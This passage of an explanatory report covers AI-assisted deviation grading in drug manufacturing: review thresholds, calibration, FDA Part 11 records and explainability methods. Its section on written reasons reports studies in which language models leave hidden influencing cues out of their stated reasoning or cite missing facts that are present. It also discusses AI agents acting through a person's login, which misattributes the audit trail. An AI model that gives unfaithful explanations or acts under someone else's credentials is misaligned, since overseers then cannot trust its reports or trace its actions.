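Experts would have to check about 6,000 passed cases and find no errors. Collecting that many would take more than five years, because the site has only about 6,000 deviations in that time and not all of them are passed. If the experts found one miss, they would need to check nearly 9,500 cases. By then the site would probably have changed its products or equipment, so the early cases would be weak evidence about current ones.

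A firm could decide to skip review only when the model is at least 99.95% confident, but it would still need the same 6,000 cases to show that the model is right 99.95% of the time when it is that confident. The firm should therefore require human review of every grave decision, whatever the confidence score.

Confidence is more useful where a miss costs less. If *L* were $20,000, the threshold would be 0.005 and the firm would need about 600 clean cases. If *L* were $2,000, it would need about 60 cases.

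The rule is also limited because *L* includes harm to patients, which firms can't value precisely even with better data. A team that wants less review can get it by choosing a small value for *L*. A firm can use the rule to justify adding reviews, but not to skip an investigation that section 211.192 requires.

### Checking whether a score is a probability

The obvious source for *p* is the model's confidence score. This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 should be correct.

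The model's score may need converting to *p*, the probability that a case is high-risk, before anyone checks it. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) notes that a language model's stated confidence refers to the label it chose. A label of "not high-risk" with a confidence of 0.97 therefore means *p* = 0.03. A threshold on confidence alone would treat this label the same way as "high-risk" at 0.97, although a wrong "high-risk" label might waste some hours of work and a wrong "not high-risk" label might lose a batch. The invented firm should set its threshold on *p*.

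To check calibration, the firm runs the frozen model on expert-graded cases that were not in its training data. The firm then sorts the cases into bands by score and compares the predicted number of high-risk cases in each band with the number the experts found. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 reports that the classifier labeled "not high-risk."

| Model's estimate of *p* | Reports | High-risk reports predicted | High-risk reports found |
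|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 (average 0.002) | 800 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.01 to 0.10 (average 0.04) | 150 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 (average 0.20) | 50 | 10 | 12 |

A reliability diagram plots predicted rates against observed rates. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each band. Here it is 0.8 × 0.003 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.04, or about 0.007.

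A firm should check the model's error in the band it intends to leave unreviewed rather than rely on the average, even when the average error is less than one percentage point. In the band where the model was surest, it predicted 1.6 high-risk reports among 800, and the experts found 4. That rate of 0.5% is two and a half times what the model predicted and ten times the cost threshold. The difference could be chance, and 800 reports are too few to settle it.

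Windmann and colleagues also recommend reporting the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It reflects both calibration and how well the model separates risky cases from safe ones. They recommend correcting poorly calibrated scores with methods such as temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. The constant is chosen to fit the outcomes in a separate set of cases. Temperature scaling makes all the probabilities more or less extreme but leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so a dangerous report that the model ranked among the safest will stay there.

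They would also repeat the checks under stress scenarios, because a model that is well calibrated on familiar data can be badly wrong on other data. Their example is a model that predicts penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation, so it illustrates the method but gives no evidence about deviation reports.

Neural networks are prone to miscalibration. The last step of a typical classifier scales its outputs to add up to 1, which makes them look like probabilities. Training keeps pushing the right label's score toward 1, even on examples the network already classifies correctly, and this can lead it to give high scores to wrong labels on new cases. The scaling also divides the whole score among the labels used in training, with no option for "neither," so the network can give a confident label to a completely unfamiliar report.

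A confidence score can be useful but still not good enough for a grave decision. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts whether a person or an AI system wrote a peer review. Its confidence averaged 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. With a threshold of 0.80, it classified 79% of the reviews automatically and got 94.7% of those right. For every 1,000 reviews, it would still make about 42 errors that no person would check.

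The evidence on language models is more discouraging. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on three public datasets, in 25 combinations, and found that stated confidence usually ranked cases well. But the models used so few different scores that an operator could set the threshold at only 1 to 13 levels, depending on the combination. GPT-4o-mini had only two levels on one dataset, so an operator who wanted to review the least certain 30% of cases might find no threshold close to that. Temperature scaling can't help, because it gives tied cases the same new score.

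Asking ten narrower questions about each case and combining the answers with a fitted formula produced up to 282 levels. The method took ten model calls per case and made the ranking worse for some strong models. It might still suit a firm that wants to read the reasons behind a score, since the system logs a short rationale for each answer.

A model's confidence can also depend on the wording of its prompt. In *PRAIB*, changing the prompt for one model, Qwen, moved more than half of its ratings from 4 to 5. A firm that edits a prompt should therefore check calibration again, even if the model has not changed.

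*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* compared seven models. To keep the error rate among unreviewed gradings at or below 5%, only about 11% to 20% of gradings could go unreviewed, even in the best runs. The hypothetical firm's threshold for grave cases is 100 times stricter.

These studies used peer reviews, school answers and general reading questions. A static classifier trained on a firm's own deviations might do much better, but the firm would have to test it to find out. It should test the review rule as well as the score. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) cautions against assuming that a lower Brier score means better decisions about what to accept and what to review, especially when both have explicit costs. The invented firm could apply each candidate rule to the same expert-graded cases, then count the reviews each rule would require and the high-risk reports it would let through.

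### Confidence flags in a batch-record study

A "confidence score" can be far from a probability, as one study from drug manufacturing shows. *From Paper to Structured JSON* (Agarwal, Bendre and Rojkova, 2026) describes a system built at MasterControl, a software vendor, that converts scanned batch records into structured data. The system reads the pages with a vision-language model, splits the text into pieces, and uses a language model to sort each piece into fields for steps, tables and calculations. It then merges and checks the results.

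The system rates its own output on several measures, such as the share of the original words it captured and whether the steps are in the right order, and combines them into a composite confidence score. The researchers label a score of 85% or more "excellent," 65% to 84% "acceptable" and 64% or less "needs review." They don't give the formula for the composite or explain why they chose these cutoffs.

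They reported results for three real records of 15, 44 and 66 pages.

| Record | Composite score | Calculations preserved | Step accuracy | Word coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation, 15 pages | 89.00% | 100% | 82.72% | 71.33% |
| Packaging, 44 pages | 82.08% | 100% | 75.09% | 54.19% |
| Metformin tablets, 66 pages | 88.77% | 100% | 80.25% | 67.00% |

No record fell into the "needs review" band, though the system captured the fine detail of the steps with only 75% to 83% accuracy. The packaging record would have needed review on word coverage alone, but its composite score put it in the "acceptable" band. Agarwal and colleagues argue that preserving meaning matters more than word coverage, and their context-aware measure was above 93% for all three records. But an average can hide one weak part when several others are perfect, and in a batch record the weak part might be a handwritten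 weight. The system reads handwriting with about 85% accuracy.

A composite of 89% therefore does not mean an 89% chance that the record is correct, so it can't be used in the cost rule. The researchers still require qualified staff to review every output before it enters a validated system, and the flags help show them where to look. The system also flags ambiguous passages when the model is highly certain, which is a sensible safeguard against confident mistakes. But the study does not report how many errors the flags caught, and the system's own developers tested it on only three records, which is too few to show whether the bands are set correctly.

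### The review load at the invented firm

The invented firm applies its triggers in a fixed order and counts each deviation once, under the first trigger that applies. It marks a report "undecided" if the classifier's confidence is low or the report is unlike the training data.

| Why a person reviews the deviation | Deviations a year | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier proposes "high-risk" | 150 | 150 |
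| The deviation is in another always-reviewed category | 250 | 250 |
| The outcome is "undecided" | 100 | 100 |
| Random 10% sample of the rest | 700 | 70 |
| **Total** | **1,200** | **570** |

That makes about 11 reviews a week, compared with the roughly 23 reports a week that staff grade now. At least 30 of the 150 "high-risk" proposals must be false alarms, because only 120 deviations a year are truly high-risk. The remaining 630 deviations would be accepted as "not high-risk" without a person reading them.

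The firm would have to defend those 630 against the "any output" wording that FDA used about AI agents in the Purolea letter. It could argue that a static classifier is not an agent, but an inspector might not agree.

The cost rule does not make the defense much easier. Reviewing the 630 would cost $63,000 a year. At $200,000 a miss, the review would pay for itself if it caught one high-risk deviation every three years. The firm could reply that it has already removed the grave categories, so a miss among the rest would cost less. At $20,000 a miss, it would need about 600 clean cases, which it could collect in less than a year by having experts check all 700 during the shadow period. The $20,000 figure assumes that nobody has filed a grave deviation under a minor category.

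The random sample would be too small to supply this evidence once the rule was in use. If reviewers found no misses among the 70 reports sampled in a year, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 4%, or 27 high-risk deviations among the 630.

A more cautious firm could have a qualified person read all 1,200 reports and use the triggers to decide how closely to read each one. The 570 would get a full independent assessment, and the other 630 would get a shorter check against the original report. This would save less time, but a person would decide on every label. It would also fit clause 10.5 of the draft, even where that clause calls for review of every output. The firm would need to measure how many errors the shorter check catches.

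## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

An inspector may ask about one of the invented firm's deviation decisions years later, whether staff review 570 deviations a year or all 1,200. By then the reviewer may have left, and the firm may have replaced the model. According to eCFR's *§ 211.180 General requirements*, a firm must keep required records associated with a batch for at least one year after the batch expires. For a drug with a three-year shelf life, that means keeping them for about four years after production.

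No US rule lists what records must contain to let a decision be reconstructed when AI contributed to it, so manufacturers have to work this out from older rules. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), a law firm's webinar announcement, describes the existing rules as flexible enough for AI if a manufacturer can justify and defend each use.

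### When Part 11 applies

21 CFR Part 11 sets the conditions under which FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper ones. Other FDA regulations, which FDA calls predicate rules, determine which records a firm must keep, and Part 11 applies when those records are electronic (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997). For a drug plant, the predicate rules are mainly in Part 211.

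Part 11 covers deviation reports that a firm keeps electronically, because section 211.100(b) in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires staff to record deviations. That section also requires them to document production and process control work as they do it. Part 11 also covers electronic versions of the investigation records that eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires, and eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* (1978) makes each investigation part of the batch record.

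Part 211 does not require a risk grade, so it is less clear whether the grade belongs in the required record. But the depth of the investigation depends on the grade, which therefore helps to justify how staff handled the deviation. The firm would struggle to convince an inspector that the grade falls outside the required record.

A firm that prints all its records may still be subject to Part 11. FDA said in *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) that it would generally not apply Part 11 if a firm printed its records and relied on the paper. But if staff still rely on the electronic version to do regulated work, FDA may treat that version as the record. FDA recommends deciding in advance which version staff will rely on and documenting the choice.

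### The provisions that matter for AI

Section 11.10 applies to closed systems, in which the people responsible for the records control access to them. The table shows how the invented firm could apply the section's main provisions and two other provisions on signatures.

| Provision | Requirement | Use at the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| 11.10(a) | Validate the system, including its ability to detect invalid or altered records | Test the classifier together with the database and review screen |
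| 11.10(b) | Produce accurate, complete copies that people can read and FDA can inspect | Export the score and model version along with the report |
| 11.10(c) | Protect records so that staff can retrieve them throughout the retention period | Keep old results readable after replacing the classifier |
| 11.10(d) and (g) | Limit access and check what each person has authority to do | Let reviewers change a grade but not the threshold |
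| 11.10(e) | Keep a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail that does not hide earlier entries | Keep the first grade visible after a correction |
| 11.10(f) | Enforce the order of steps, as appropriate | Hide the AI's label until the reviewer enters a grade |
| 11.50 | Show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means | Display "approved risk grade" beside the name |
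| 11.70 | Link each signature to its record so that nobody can transfer it by ordinary means | Tie the signature to one version of the report |

The check on the order of steps is especially useful for human review. If the firm claims that reviewers grade each report before seeing the AI's label, it can have the software enforce that order and keep a record as evidence. A written instruction alone would document only what reviewers were supposed to do.

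Part 11 also requires a person who signs several records in one session without biometrics to use at least two components, such as a user ID and password, for the first signing. Each later signing requires at least one component that only the signer can use. A reviewer approving 20 labels could therefore enter the user ID once and the password for each label.

FDA said in the 2003 guidance that it does not intend to enforce four of these provisions while it reconsiders Part 11: 11.10(a) on validation, (b) on copies, (c) on retention and (e) on audit trails. The policy was meant to be temporary, but FDA still listed the guidance as final in July 2026, almost 23 years later. FDA does enforce the provisions on access, authority, order of steps and signatures.

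FDA's policy of restraint in enforcing Part 11 gives drug makers only limited freedom, because the CGMP rules impose many of the same requirements. Section 211.68(b), as reproduced in the eCFR, requires controls so that only authorized people change records, and backups that are exact, complete and secure from alteration or loss. Sections 211.100 and 211.180 still require firms to document their work promptly and retain the records. A firm that deleted the history of a deviation grade could not use the Part 11 policy to excuse a CGMP violation.

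### What Part 11 leaves out

FDA wrote Part 11 in 1997 for systems in which people entered and changed data. Section 11.10(e) refers to "operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete records. Part 11 does not mention AI, and a classifier's label is not an operator's entry. A cautious firm would still log the model's outputs as carefully as its reviewers' entries rather than rely on a narrow reading of "operator."

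Section 11.10(e) covers actions that create, modify or delete a record, not reading one, so it does not require the firm to record which explanation appeared on the screen or how long the reviewer had it open. Part 11 also does not require anyone to explain a decision. A valid signature could show that a reviewer approved a grade at 09:19, but not why she approved it or whether she had read the report.

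FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) says that data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate (ALCOA). A record can meet all five criteria even if the decision it describes was a bad one. For an AI-assisted decision, the record should distinguish what the model produced from what a named person decided. It must be readable, and the system must save it as the work happens. The firm should keep the original output or a faithful copy, and the entry must match what occurred.

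The 2018 guidance also covers metadata, the information needed to understand a piece of data. FDA's example is the number 23, which means nothing without a unit such as milligrams. Similarly, a reviewer can't interpret a score of 0.06 unless the record shows which model produced it and what it estimates. FDA expects firms to keep all metadata needed to reconstruct a CGMP activity for as long as they must keep the data.

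FDA says the audit trail for a laboratory instrument that separates and measures chemicals should include the user's name, the time, the settings used to measure each peak and details of any reprocessing. Those settings affect how large a peak appears, much as an AI model's threshold affects which label a deviation receives. The guidance does not discuss AI, but this similarity is a good reason for the firm to save the threshold.

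People who review a record should also review the audit trail of changes to its data, just as often. Before releasing a batch, the quality unit would therefore review any changes to the batch's deviation grades. FDA allows firms to review some technical logs, such as those showing whether an instrument was running, on a risk-based schedule. FDA still listed this guidance as final in June 2026. The regulations it cites for each ALCOA attribute are binding.

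### The record of one deviation decision

Suppose the invented firm has put its classifier into use and a qualified person reads every report. At 08:40 on 3 March, an operator reports that filling line 2 stopped for 14 minutes, four minutes longer than allowed, and restarted after a sensor reset. The entries below are invented. The last column gives the source of the duty to keep each field, or marks the field as the firm's own practice.

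| Field | Invented entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its fingerprint | Version 1 of the report, with fingerprint 7c1e…a90b | CGMP for the report; company practice for the fingerprint |
| Data source | Deviation system, filling line 2, operator's entry at 08:40 | FDA's 2018 guidance on metadata |
| Model version | Classifier 2.3 | Company practice, supported by the guidance on metadata |
| Threshold version | Review rule 5: below 0.10 is "not high-risk" and 0.10 to 0.50 is "undecided" | Company practice, supported by the guidance on metadata |
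| Score | Estimated chance of high risk: 0.06 | Draft Annex 22 for logging during testing; company practice in daily use |
| Output | "Not high-risk" | CGMP duty to check computer output for accuracy |
| Explanation shown | Highlighted words: "sensor reset" | Company practice |
| Time shown | 09:12 | Company practice |
| Reviewer | J. Reyes, quality unit | Section 11.50 for an electronic signature |
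| Decision and reason | Agreed: "Short stop; no contact with open vials reported" | CGMP duty to justify the deviation; company practice for the reason for agreeing with the AI |
| Signature meaning | Approved risk grade, 09:19 | Section 11.50 |
| Later changes | Supervisor amended the report at 15:40; Reyes changed the grade to "high-risk" at 10:05 on 4 March | Section 11.10(e) and CGMP controls on changes |

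The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the text. Changing even one character should produce a different code, so the firm can later check whether an archived report is the one the model received. The firm cannot recover the text from the fingerprint, so it must also keep the report.

At 15:40 in this invented example, the supervisor added to the report that the operator had reached over open vials to reset the sensor. The classifier scored the new version at 0.08 and again proposed "not high-risk." Reyes read the addition, changed the grade and opened a full investigation. The system saved the second report, score and signature as a new version instead of replacing the first.

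Six months later, an inspector reads the amended report and asks why Reyes approved "not high-risk" when an operator had reached over open vials. The firm can reply that the report she approved did not mention this. It retrieves version 1, recalculates its fingerprint and shows that it matches the fingerprint stored with the score and signature. The audit trail shows who added the sentence about the operator and when Reyes changed the grade.

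If the system had saved only the latest text and no fingerprint, the firm could show that Reyes had signed before the amendment, but it could not prove what the earlier version said. The inspector might reasonably wonder whether she had overlooked the danger. A fingerprint also offers little protection if whoever edits the report can edit the fingerprint too. FDA recommends giving administrator rights, including the power to alter files and settings, to people who are not responsible for the records' content.

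Other missing fields would leave different questions unanswered. Suppose the firm lowers the cutoff for "undecided" from 0.10 to 0.05 in June. Without the threshold version, the software's handling of the March score of 0.06 would appear to violate its rule. Without the time shown, nobody could tell whether Reyes had seven minutes or five seconds before signing. Five seconds would be strong evidence that she did not read carefully, though seven minutes would not prove that she did.

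The firm can also check the record by running classifier 2.3 on version 1 again. To do this, it needs the frozen model and the software that prepared the text, not just a version number. Section 211.68(b) has a similar, older requirement that firms keep a written record of the program and its validation data when automation eliminates certain data, such as laboratory calculations.

This level of detail is practical for 1,200 reports a year but not for every vial. A hypothetical inspection machine that checks 300 vials a minute would make 144,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift. Its operator could record the model and threshold once per batch, save each vial's score and result under that entry, and start a new entry whenever the settings change. Section 211.188 requires complete information about each batch but does not specify whether that includes every image.

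### The query log in a manufacturing database benchmark

*Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Bhetwal, Bastakoti and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with a log designed partly around Part 11. A user asks a question in ordinary English, and a language model turns it into SQL, the language used to query databases. Software checks that the query only reads data, and only from permitted tables. The user sees the query before the system runs it.

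The log is append-only, so the system can add entries, but the model and the software connecting it to the database cannot change old ones. It includes the time, user, model, generated SQL, result of the software check, number of rows returned and some speed measurements. It also keeps failed attempts, much as FDA expects laboratories to record incomplete and aborted instrument runs.

The researchers tested four small models on a laptop, using 60 questions about an artificial database of about 63,000 rows. They did not test the quality of the log. Llama 3.1 8B produced acceptable queries for 56 questions and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B for 53, but an acceptable query could still return the wrong data. On a 0-to-1 score comparing the returned rows with those from a reference query, Llama averaged 0.30 and Qwen 0.34. The researchers concluded that people still needed to review both the SQL and its results.

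The log would not be enough to reconstruct that review, because its listed fields do not include the returned rows or the user's decision. Bhetwal and colleagues note that a query whose date boundary is off by one day can return partly different data. If the correct and incorrect queries both found 12 batches, a reviewer could not detect the mistake from the row count. Rerunning the saved SQL might not return the same rows, because staff could have changed the database in the meantime.

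A drug maker could fix this by saving the returned rows with a fingerprint, or by keeping a copy of the database as it stood at the time. It would also need to record what the user concluded and why. Showing the SQL on the screen offers limited protection, because the researchers designed the system for engineers and quality specialists who cannot query the database themselves. Many of them may be unable to spot an error in the query.

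### Models that change and outputs that vary

The invented classifier is easy to rerun because the firm has a frozen copy. The firm may not be able to do this with a hosted language model. If the supplier changes the model without notice and provides only a general product name, the firm cannot show which version produced an answer last year. Recordkeeping alone cannot control such changes, but the firm should save the complete output and whatever version information the supplier provides. It could also send the model the same test questions each day and keep the answers. A different answer could reveal a change, but identical answers would not prove that nothing had changed.

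How a system is hosted can affect which Part 11 requirements apply. If the people responsible for the records do not control access to the system, it is an open system under section 11.3. Section 11.30 then requires additional measures as necessary, such as encryption and suitable digital signature standards. Before sending any records to a supplier, a firm should agree with the supplier on who will control access to them.

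Even an unchanged language model may answer a repeated question differently. Bhetwal and colleagues set their models to be nearly deterministic and ran each question only once, but they warned that small differences in hardware calculations might prevent another run from reproducing the results exactly. Rerunning a model is therefore not a reliable substitute for saving its first answer.

Staff may also ask a model to try again until they like the result. FDA prohibits a similar practice in laboratories, where repeating a test until it passes is called "testing into compliance." FDA also expects laboratories that reprocess data to keep every result for review. FDA's guidance does not cover language models, but the same concern applies if an employee generates five summaries of an investigation and keeps the one that omits a problem. A firm using language models for regulated work should save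 all five summaries and have the employee explain the choice.

Prompts to an AI system can also be records. FDA treats an email authorizing batch release as a CGMP record, along with other electronic communications that support CGMP activities, and prompts are not obviously exempt. If an operator first enters a weight in a chat window, that message may be the original record, even if the AI later copies the weight into a form. FDA does not allow staff to write data on scrap paper and discard it after copying, so deleting the chat would be hard to defend.

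The case for keeping prompts used only for drafting is weaker. In 2003, FDA said that validation "would not be important" for a word processor used only to write procedures. A language model contributes content that a word processor does not, as the Purolea case showed, but staff still follow the approved procedure. The firm could reasonably keep that procedure and evidence of the quality unit's review without saving every request to shorten a paragraph. It should save more if the AI supplied a technical limit or a reason that the reviewers relied on.

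When a system retrieves company documents and adds them to the prompt, the record should identify each document and its version, and preserve the passages the model received. A link to the current procedure is not enough, because the procedure may have changed since the model used it.

### AI agents that use a person's account

If an AI agent works through Reyes's account, the audit trail will falsely attribute the agent's changes to her. FDA objects to shared logins because they prevent a firm from identifying who acted, and an agent using a person's login causes the same problem.

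Signatures are subject to stricter rules. Part 11 defines an electronic signature as one that an individual executes, adopts or authorizes. Each signature must be unique to one individual, and only its genuine owner may use it. These requirements make it difficult to argue that Reyes could tell an agent to sign for her, even though the definition includes the word "authorizes". Section 11.10(j) also requires written policies that hold people responsible for actions under their signatures, so Reyes would be responsible for approvals the agent signed without her seeing them.

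An AI agent should have its own account with limited permissions and no ability to sign. The record should show who started the agent, what it did and who checked the result. The database system built by Bhetwal and colleagues partly follows this arrangement. Its AI reads the data through a dedicated read-only account, and the log identifies the user who asked the question. When automated equipment performs a significant production step, section 211.188(b)(11) requires the batch record to identify the person who checked the step, so an entry of "AI agent" would not meet the requirement.

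### How long to keep shadow outputs

Under FDA's 2018 guidance, data become a CGMP record when someone generates them to satisfy a CGMP requirement. The invented firm could therefore argue that the classifier's early, experimental labels from shadow mode are not CGMP records. That argument is much weaker if the firm plans to use the results to show that the classifier works, because section 211.68 requires automated equipment to perform its function satisfactorily.

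Inspectors could still ask for the labels even if the firm called them experimental. FDA says it routinely requests and reviews records that contain CGMP information, even if nobody created them to satisfy a CGMP requirement. Deleting records of disagreements between the AI and staff would also look bad if one of them concerned a dangerous deviation. The firm should save every shadow output, including failed runs, with the same model, threshold and input details as the record above. It can use access controls to hide the labels from the people grading deviations while keeping them available to inspectors.

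No US rule sets a retention period specifically for shadow outputs. A sensible minimum is to keep them for as long as the firm may need to defend its decision to use the model. Suppose the invented firm runs the classifier in shadow mode in 2027 and uses it until the end of 2030. If the last batch affected by the classifier's labels expires at the end of 2033, the firm must keep that batch's records until at least the end of 2034. It should keep the 2027 shadow results for as long, because they help explain why it trusted the classifier.

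## Explaining the AI's decisions

A person who asks a firm to explain an AI-assisted decision may want an account of what happened, a list of the inputs that drove the model's output, or a scientific reason for the decision. Firms can easily supply the wrong one. The invented record of 3 March, in which Reyes approved "not high-risk" for a stopped filling line, contains all three.

| Demand | Who needs it most | Answer in the invented record |
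|---|---|---|
| What happened | An inspector reconstructing the decision years later | Version 1 of the report, classifier 2.3, a score of 0.06 and Reyes's signature at 09:19 |
| Which inputs drove the output | An investigator finding out why the model misgraded a case | The highlighted words "sensor reset" |
| Why the decision was sound | The reviewer, before signing | "Short stop; no contact with open vials reported" |

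The words "sensor reset" may have lowered the classifier's score, but resetting a sensor does not make a stop harmless. Reyes's reason concerns patient safety, though it may not have affected the score. Section 211.100 requires firms to justify deviations, so an inspector will probably ask for the reason as well as the record, and a list of influential words does not provide that reason.

Definitions of explainability tend to cover only the inputs to a decision. The *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report*, from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), cites a medical device standard that defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand. A model could meet that definition while relying on a factor that no scientist would accept.

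### Feature review in draft Annex 22

Section 8 of the draft published by PIC/S covers how to explain a model's decisions during testing. Under clause 8.1, the system should record which features in the test data contributed to each classification or decision. A feature is a pattern in the input, such as a word, a sensor trend or a shape in an image. Where applicable, firms should use methods such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps to highlight the main features. Under clause 8.2, someone should review the features before the firm approves the test results, to check that the model relied on relevant and appropriate ones.

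Neither clause requires an explanation of each decision in daily use. Romero-Obon and colleagues go further by including SHAP and LIME among the tools operators use to check, approve or override outputs.

The deviation tool that Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online gave reports a low or medium grade when they lacked words such as "sterile". A feature review should find this kind of fault, but a reviewer who saw only test reports from the sterile site might have approved "sterile" as a sensible sign of risk. The fault would have shown up only in reports without the word, so the test data needed to include packaging deviations too.

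### SHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, divides a model's output among its features. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it. The software starts from the model's average output, adds the features one at a time and notes how much each changes the output. Because the change can depend on which features came earlier, it averages over every possible order:

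φᵢ = (1 / *n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature *i*, *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over all *n*! ways to order them. *S* is the set of features that come before *i* in a given order, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only those features are known.

Suppose the invented classifier's average score is 0.10, and a report that mentions both open vials and an unapproved restart scores 0.70. The report's score would be 0.30 with only the open vials known and 0.20 with only the restart known.

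| Order | Open vials add | Restart adds |
|---|---|---|
| Open vials first | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Restart first | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.35** | **0.25** |

The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between this report's score and the average. Separately, the two facts would add only 0.20 and 0.10. The other 0.30 comes from their combination, and SHAP splits it equally between them. An investigator would want to know about this combined effect but can't see it from the two values alone.

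Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so software usually estimates the Shapley values or takes shortcuts. It also has to decide how to represent an unknown feature, because most models need every input. It usually fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the results, but the choice of those values matters when features are correlated.

A hypothetical process model receives readings from two temperature sensors in one tank. The sensors always agree, but the model uses only sensor A, and a high reading from it raises the risk score by 0.30. To explain the score, the software adds the two readings one at a time, in both orders, and averages the credit each sensor gets. If it fills in missing readings with randomly chosen ones, sensor A gets the full 0.30 and sensor B gets nothing. If it fills them in to match the reading already added, whichever sensor is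 added first gets the 0.30, so each sensor averages 0.15.

Both calculations are valid, but the second could lead an investigator to waste days on sensor B. Which sensor the model used was also arbitrary, since a model that used only sensor B would have made identical predictions. Reporting one combined contribution for sensors whose readings move together avoids the problem.

### LIME and heat maps

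LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) explains a model's decision on one case by fitting a simpler model that approximates it near that case. To explain how a classifier scored a deviation report, the software makes several hundred copies of the report with different words removed and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the classifier's score from the words present, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. LIME presents the words with the largest coefficients as the explanation.

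The software removes words at random, so two runs can explain the same output differently. This is most likely when no word affects the score much. For example, if a hypothetical report scores 0.06 and no single word changes that by more than 0.01, one run might rank "sensor reset" first and the next "restart". A classifier can therefore meet the draft's requirement of identical outputs for identical inputs even though its explanations vary.

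Using the same random seed each time would make LIME's explanation repeatable but no more accurate. A firm would do better to run LIME several times with different seeds and keep only the words that rank near the top in every run. It should also check that the formula's scores match the classifier's on the altered copies, because a formula that predicts those scores poorly cannot explain the classifier's decisions.

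Heat maps color the parts of an image that most affected the output. One way to make them is to cover a small patch of a vial image, run the model again and measure how much the score changes, then repeat this across the image.

A heat map can highlight a defect even when the model is responding to something else in the same place. Suppose every cracked vial in a training set came from an older line, where a lamp left a bright reflection on the neck. The model might learn to reject vials with the reflection. If the cracks were also at the neck, the map would highlight the neck, and a reviewer who saw a crack there would assume the model had detected it. On a newer line with different lamps, the model could pass cracked vials. The firm could find this fault by photographing the same cracked and intact vials under both lines' lamps.

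Pictures may be especially likely to mislead reviewers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, cites earlier research in which misleading visual cues often persuaded people more than errors in text did.

### Models that people can read

*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, distinguishes between explanations added to a model and models that people can understand from their structure, such as decision trees, sets of rules and linear models with few features.

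The invented firm could replace its text classifier with a point system. A deviation would get three points for contact with open product, two for occurring in a sterile area and one for a stop beyond the time limit. Four or more points would make it high-risk. If line 2 is in a sterile area, the stop of 3 March would get three points based on the first version of the report, and six after the supervisor added that the operator had reached over open vials. Anyone could see that this addition made the deviation high-risk.

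But someone still has to turn the report into points, and the first version would get a low grade because the operator left out the important fact. The points can also be wrong. A failed air filter in a sterile area would get only two points, though it could threaten every open vial. An expert could notice that error by reading the point system before the firm used it, which is much harder with a neural network.

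### Written reasons from language models

A language model's explanation of its answer is also generated text, so it may not match what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" when it matches the process that produced the answer. Drapeau argues that a plausible explanation can be worse for a regulator than no explanation if it creates confidence that the evidence does not support.

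*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes two experiments on whether AI models accurately explain their answers. Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues to answer questions but left them out of their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues later found that newer reasoning models seldom disclosed hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested small open models on claims that information is missing, a reason quality staff also give. The models chose among several candidates with short profiles, then stated which one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific answers, the profile contained the fact the model said was missing. The equivalent in a drug plant would be an AI justifying a low grade "because the report does not mention open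 vials" when the report does mention them.

Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the model again. In one of three sets of tests, adding the fact changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The other two sets showed no clear difference.

Asking a model for a reason can also change its answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) describes an experiment on affordable housing in which between one-fifth and more than one-third of the models' main choices changed when they were asked to give a rationale before answering. A firm that adds "explain your answer" to the prompt after testing a model may therefore be using a system it has not tested.

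The best case for written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. Five other models acted as the observers, and each made its predictions with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

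gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 84%, for example, the gain would be 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including medical and business ones, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides.

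But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. A reviewer who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to doubt it.

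These results support using the AI's written reason to suggest where to look, but not filing it as the scientific justification for a decision. That justification has to come from someone who has checked the facts.

### What a firm can check instead

A firm can require a language model to cite a source passage for each claim. Software can confirm that the passage exists in the right version of the document, and a person can judge whether it supports the claim. Checking these citations is quick when the source is a two-page deviation report, but it doesn't reveal what the model left out.

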